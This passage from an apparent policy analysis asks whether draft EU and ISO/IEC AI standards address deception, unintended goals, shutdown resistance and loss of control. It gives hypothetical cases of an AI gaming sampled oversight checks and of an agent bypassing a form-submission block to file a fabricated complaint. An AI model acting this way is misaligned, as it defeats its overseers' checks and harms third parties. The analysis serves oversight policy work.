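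National bodies could close more of the gap themselves. After the Office Open XML vote, Sweden's national body required members to take part in the work before they could vote. Others could copy that rule and treat all the subsidiaries of one company as a single member. A waiting period for new members would also shut out people who learn about a standard late and have a genuine interest in it, as Updegrove pointed out when raising the idea. JTC 21 accepted that drawback when it reserved its small drafting groups for experts who were already active. This prevents a last-minute influx, but it also protects whatever advantage the companies in those groups already had.

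## What consensus drafting does to alignment concerns

Even when no company captures a standards committee, its experts may leave out an idea because the law does not mention it, they cannot agree on a test for it, or nobody raised it. Four alignment concerns are specific enough to look for in the texts: an AI system might deceive the people who oversee it, pursue a goal its developers did not intend, resist shutdown, or escape human control.

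CEN, CENELEC, ISO and IEC sell the full texts of their standards but offer free samples, which usually contain the table of contents, the scope and many of the definitions. A sample is enough to show whether a concern has its own clause, though a passing mention could still be in the paid pages.

### The risk management draft

JTC 21's draft on risk management, prEN 18228, is the obvious place for all four concerns. It went to public enquiry on 7 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, which reproduces the opening pages. In Germany, people could comment from 11 September to 11 November, and DIN offered the text from €173.40 (*AI Risk Management*, 2026).

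The draft describes a cycle in which a provider writes down its criteria for acceptable risk, identifies its system's hazards, estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, and tests the system. The provider then adds safeguards, judges the remaining risk, and keeps collecting information once the system is in use. The criteria must be objective, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

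The definition of a hazard as any "potential source of harm" is broad enough to include a system that lies to its operator. Two notes to the definition explain that cyber threats can be hazards or cause them, but there is no similar note about a system's own behaviour. Deception, shutdown and loss of control do not appear in the scope, headings or definitions in the free sample. Unintended goals come up only indirectly, in a definition taken from the AI Act that says an AI system can have "explicit or implicit objectives".

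Annex A gives five pages of example hazards and the harm they could lead to, but only people who buy the document can read it. The annex is not binding. Even if it lists deception, a provider would have no specific duty to test for it, though a provider that ignored a listed hazard might have to explain why.

The scope narrowed during drafting. In February 2026, ETUC described a draft on risks with "potential impacts on individuals, organisations, markets and society at large" and noted that a revised scope was awaiting approval. The May draft's scope covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and no longer mentions society. This matches the Commission's request more closely, so the drafters probably made the change to follow the law, not because they objected to covering large-scale risks. But a provider worried about loss of control now has to describe it as a risk to people's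 health or rights.

### The drafts on human oversight and robustness

In early 2026, a single draft covered human oversight, logging and transparency. Human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows its contents list. The draft contains requirements for "intervention functions", which let a designated person disregard, override or reverse an output, or bring the system to a safe state. Other clauses cover how quickly someone must react and cases where nobody can intervene in real time. The draft therefore seems to require a working way to stop the system, but no heading covers a system that works against the person trying to stop it.

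The headings cover that person's own weaknesses in more detail. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, has one clause on awareness and another on testing. The German enquiry on this draft ended on 7 October, according to DIN.

Robustness is further behind. It used to share a draft with accuracy, and DIN listed "high-level horizontal requirements" for that draft, meaning general requirements for all kinds of AI system. DIN now lists robustness as a separate project, prEN 18229-5, with a start date of 4 August 2026 and no public text.

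*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the best guide to the likely content of those standards. It describes robustness as resilience, including to errors, faults and inconsistencies in a system's surroundings. It also mentions measures to prevent "harmful or undesirable behaviours", which drafters could interpret to include the pursuit of an unintended goal.

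### The ISO/IEC texts

SC 42's technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), comes closest to naming alignment concerns. It defines a safe state as one that neither involves nor leads to "unwanted consequences or loss of control". It also classes uncertain states as unsafe, so operators who can't tell what state a system is in should not assume it is safe. One clause sets requirements for controllability, including some for systems that continue to learn in use.

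The introduction, however, describes the document as mainly guidance, and nobody has to follow it. The "controller" may be a person or "another external agent", so one AI system could supervise another. Control means comparing a system's output with the expected output and correcting any mismatch. That suits a machine that drifts off course, but a deceptive system could produce the output its controller expects.

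ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard, is more general. The scope in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* mentions none of the four concerns. An organisation that worries about deception can add it to its own risk assessment. The detailed controls are in the paid text.

The table shows what the public parts of the other three texts reveal.

| Concern | prEN 18228, risk management | prEN 18229-3, human oversight | TS 8200, controllability |
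|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving overseers | Absent from the sample | Absent from the headings | Absent from the sample |
| Pursuing unintended goals | Only mentioned, as "implicit objectives" | Absent from the headings | Absent from the sample |
| Resisting shutdown | Absent from the sample | Means of stopping required, resistance absent | Means of control advised, resistance absent |
| Loss of control | Absent from the sample | Means of intervention required, concern not named | Mentioned in a definition |

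### How a concern changes on the way

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems include articles on human oversight and robustness but none on misaligned goals. A drafter who wants to cover misaligned goals has to fit them under an existing heading, and the choice of heading changes what a provider looks for.

Human oversight requirements mostly concern the overseer's abilities. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises Article 14 as saying that overseers should understand what a system can do, interpret its outputs correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and know when to override or stop it. VDE, the German electrotechnical association, likewise explains oversight as a way to reduce automation bias, for example with a stop mechanism. Both accounts address the danger that a careless person will trust a fallible machine, but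 alignment researchers also worry that a machine could mislead someone who is careful.

Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects 4 per cent of applicants, and a recruiter checks a random sample of its decisions. If the errors are independent, the recruiter has a 13 per cent chance of finding none in 50 decisions (0.96 to the power of 50) and about a 0.03 per cent chance of finding none in 200, so checking more decisions solves the problem. But if the software can predict which decisions the recruiter will check and avoids errors only in those, the recruiter will find none in either sample. Training the recruiter to be more sceptical won't help unless it leads them to check in a different way.

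Consensus drafting also narrows robustness to something that can be tested without asking whether the system is pursuing the right goal. A typical test disturbs a system's input or surroundings and measures how far its performance falls. A hospital booking system meant to shorten waiting times might learn to do so by discouraging patients with complicated conditions. It would pass the test if waiting times stayed low when some of the data was missing, and making it more robust would only make it discourage those patients more reliably.

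According to ETUC, SC 42's draft on "AI-enhanced nudging" contains requirements for organisations that design such nudges. Those requirements would not easily cover a model that learned to manipulate people without anyone designing it to do so.

Translating an alignment concern into a duty has advantages. A stop function is useful whatever made the system misbehave, and engineers can build one without settling whether a model can "intend" anything. Companies that find talk of deceptive AI far-fetched can still agree that an operator should be able to switch a system off. Problems arise when a provider treats the duty as a complete answer to the original concern.

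### The Oxford interviews

AI bias went through a similar process several years earlier. Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 AI standards experts for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* about whether international standards could make large language models fairer. They spoke to people who write standards, people who use them, and people at competing organisations, because standards-makers have an interest in standards being the solution.

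Many interviewees doubted that standards bodies were equipped for questions of value. One explained that the field developed around measurement and had little tradition of addressing social questions. Committees tend to agree on a proper procedure instead of resolving the ethical dispute. One ISO/IEC technical report, for example, treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not directly address fairness.

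Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, find the same avoidance in two documents that JTC 21 approved. They see a risk that the final European standards will be either too vague to guide anyone or too rigid for the variety of AI systems and social values.

Some of the disagreement is between countries. Under the American four-fifths rule, selecting a protected group at less than 80 per cent of the most favoured group's rate may indicate discrimination. If an employer hires 30 per cent of male applicants, hiring fewer than 24 per cent of female applicants would raise suspicion. One interviewee said that deploying a standard based on this rule would be illegal in the UK.

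The other main problem was that AI changed faster than the standards. Researchers had developed good methods for reducing bias in systems that sort people or things into categories, and committees wrote standards with those systems in mind. Then companies released language models that produce free text for thousands of purposes. ISO and IEC's 2024 technical specification on treating bias covers "classification and regression" tasks, as its title states, and Roberts and Ziosi question how far it applies to language models.

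Attempts to include more people also slowed the work, because newcomers reopened points the committee had nearly agreed on. One participant estimated that it takes more than 18 months to become comfortable in the process. An alignment researcher who joined to explain a new test might therefore find the test outdated before learning how to get it into a draft.

Roberts and Ziosi warn that their case is not representative of every subject. The conflict over values may be milder for alignment than for bias, because countries disagree about what is fair but few would defend a system that hides its actions from its own operator. This may hold only until a committee has to decide how much performance a provider should give up for more control. The problem of speed is probably worse for alignment, because tests for deception are less mature than the methods for measuring bias were when committees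 began to standardise them.

### Four explanations for the gaps

JTC 21 has no standard for testing the most capable models for dangerous tendencies because the European Commission did not ask for one. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) covers risks that arise from the design of high-risk systems "in view of their intended purpose". It leaves out the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.

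The Commission's request does not fully explain these omissions. The JRC expects the standards to cover high-risk systems that contain a general-purpose model, so an agent that screens job applicants is within their scope even if the model inside it is not. SC 42 does not work under the request, yet its TS 8200 has no clause on deception. ETUC's description of a newer SC 42 project on large language models includes testing, bias, risk management and security, but none of the four concerns.

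**There is no agreed test for deception.** The request calls for "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable, and prEN 18228 repeats that the state of the art need not include research at an experimental stage. A drafter would therefore struggle to write a binding clause on deception. But nobody needs a test to mention deception in a definition or a list of example hazards, so the lack of one explains why a requirement is missing much better than why the word is.

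National bodies do use their power to object. ETUC reported in February 2026 that the quality management draft, which Working Group 2 had approved unanimously, failed its public enquiry. Too few countries voted in favour, they represented too small a share of the population, and the draft drew 1,288 comments. The editor proposed a response to each comment, and the group set aside five days in London for those still in dispute. CEN and CENELEC published the standard that July. However, no public record connects any of those comments to alignment or shows a country opposing an alignment clause in another draft.

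Alignment concerns may never have been proposed to JTC 21. ETUC counts 195 people eligible for the committee's 2025 survey, of whom 146 replied. Only a handful of participants are publicly known to come from AI safety organisations. Roberts and Ziosi heard that OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent from standards work, and they found that standards bodies' links with government AI safety institutes appeared weak. The AI Standards Lab published entries on deception that a committee could copy, but there is no public evidence that anyone submitted them before Working Group 2 set aside its Risk Catalogue.

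Anyone who buys prEN 18228 can narrow this down by reading Annex A. If the annex lists deception as a hazard but no clause requires a test for it, the likely reason is that there was no agreed method. If the annex also omits deception, either members opposed including it or nobody suggested it. Only the group's confidential comment records could show which, but it seems more likely that nobody suggested it, because one more example in a non-binding annex would put little burden on companies.

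### The Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, finalized in July 2025, lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks. Providers of the most capable models must assess these risks if they sign the code. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and includes misalignment, deception and resistance to changes in the model's goals among the possible causes.

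Unlike JTC 21's standards, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was drafted under thirteen independent experts, who chaired the work. One was Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has often warned about the risks of advanced AI. Around 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment. The chairs' message in Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes four working groups and invites everyone, including people who had not read earlier drafts, to read the new one on a public website. The chairs promised to use the feedback in a final round, but they did not need national delegations to agree on each clause, and they finished in about ten months.

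Companies could argue against a passage on loss of control, and those that disliked the result could refuse to sign, as Meta did, but they could not stop others from signing. In JTC 21, a company that persuades enough national bodies can delay a standard for everybody.

The drafting method only partly explains why loss of control received the space it did. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, and one of its recitals mentions problems of control related to alignment with human intent. This gave the chairs a legal basis for addressing the subject, which JTC 21's experts lack. The choice of chairs also mattered, since a group with other interests might have given loss of control less space. A few appointed experts can preserve a minority concern more easily than a committee can, but fewer people can stop them if they get something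 wrong.

Formal standards may eventually follow. Article 40 of the EU AI Act provides for standardisation requests on general-purpose models "as applicable". But Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that the Commission had decided to try out the Code first, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. Some of the Code's tests may be out of date by then. Drafters would still have a text that names deception and loss of control, and anyone who wanted to leave out those risks would have to argue for removing them.

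The request for high-risk systems may offer an earlier opportunity. The version adopted in June 2025 expires on 28 February 2027, a month before the publication date iTeh Standards lists for prEN 18228. If the Commission has to extend the request, it could ask for the example hazards to include deception and resistance to shutdown. But it may prefer to change only the date, since new content could delay the standards again.

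### Process standards and an agent that gets round a restriction

Roberts and Ziosi argue that standards bodies should describe well-established management practices and leave detailed, fast-changing methods to quicker organisations, such as MLCommons and the AI safety institutes. They would therefore not expect a formal standard to contain a test for deception. A standard could require a company to evaluate its model, for instance, and MLCommons could supply the benchmark.

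There is a good case for this division of labour. A general duty to search for hazards outlasts any list of them and covers dangers the drafters didn't foresee. Auditors can also check whether a company keeps records and acts on them, even when experts disagree about what goes on inside a model.

Suppose a developer is evaluating an agent built on a general-purpose model. The agent has live internet access but is blocked from submitting forms on outside websites. It gets around the block and sends a made-up complaint to a city council. Nobody at the company notices for two months, and the company then cuts off internet access for its evaluations.

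Process standards could help with much of this without mentioning alignment. A fixed schedule for reviewing logs might shorten the two months, and a reporting procedure would specify who has to call the council. Cutting off internet access is the kind of corrective action a management system should produce. Some AI companies already have such a system, and Roberts and Ziosi cite Anthropic among those that had begun to use ISO/IEC 42001. Even if the company in the example also used the standard, the case would not show that the standard had failed, because nobody could know how many similar incidents would have gone unnoticed without it.

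Finding the hazard beforehand is harder. If a developer scores an agent on completed tasks, bypassing a restriction to finish one looks like success. Somebody has to decide in advance that this counts as a failure, even when nobody gets hurt.

The European drafts do not require that decision. Under prEN 18228, an action is a harm only if it injures someone's health or interferes with fundamental rights, and property damage counts only if it could lead to one of these. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), the enquiry draft of EN 18286, defines a "nonconformity" as failure to meet a requirement, which must be "stated and obligatory". An agent that ignores a restriction therefore triggers the nonconformity procedure only if the company has made the restriction a requirement. Neither standard would normally cover an internal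 evaluation of a general-purpose model, since both support the rules for high-risk systems.

Adding the example "the system bypasses a restriction in order to complete its task" to Annex A of prEN 18228 could close part of the gap. Assessors could often tell from logs whether this happened, so they would not have to judge the system's motives, and the drafters would not have to agree on a theory of misaligned goals. This check would miss a system that hides its actions from the logs. The German enquiry has closed, so a new proposal would need the support of someone already in the working group. The example could also go in JTC 21's checklist for AI risks, which Portail Qualité lists as still in development.
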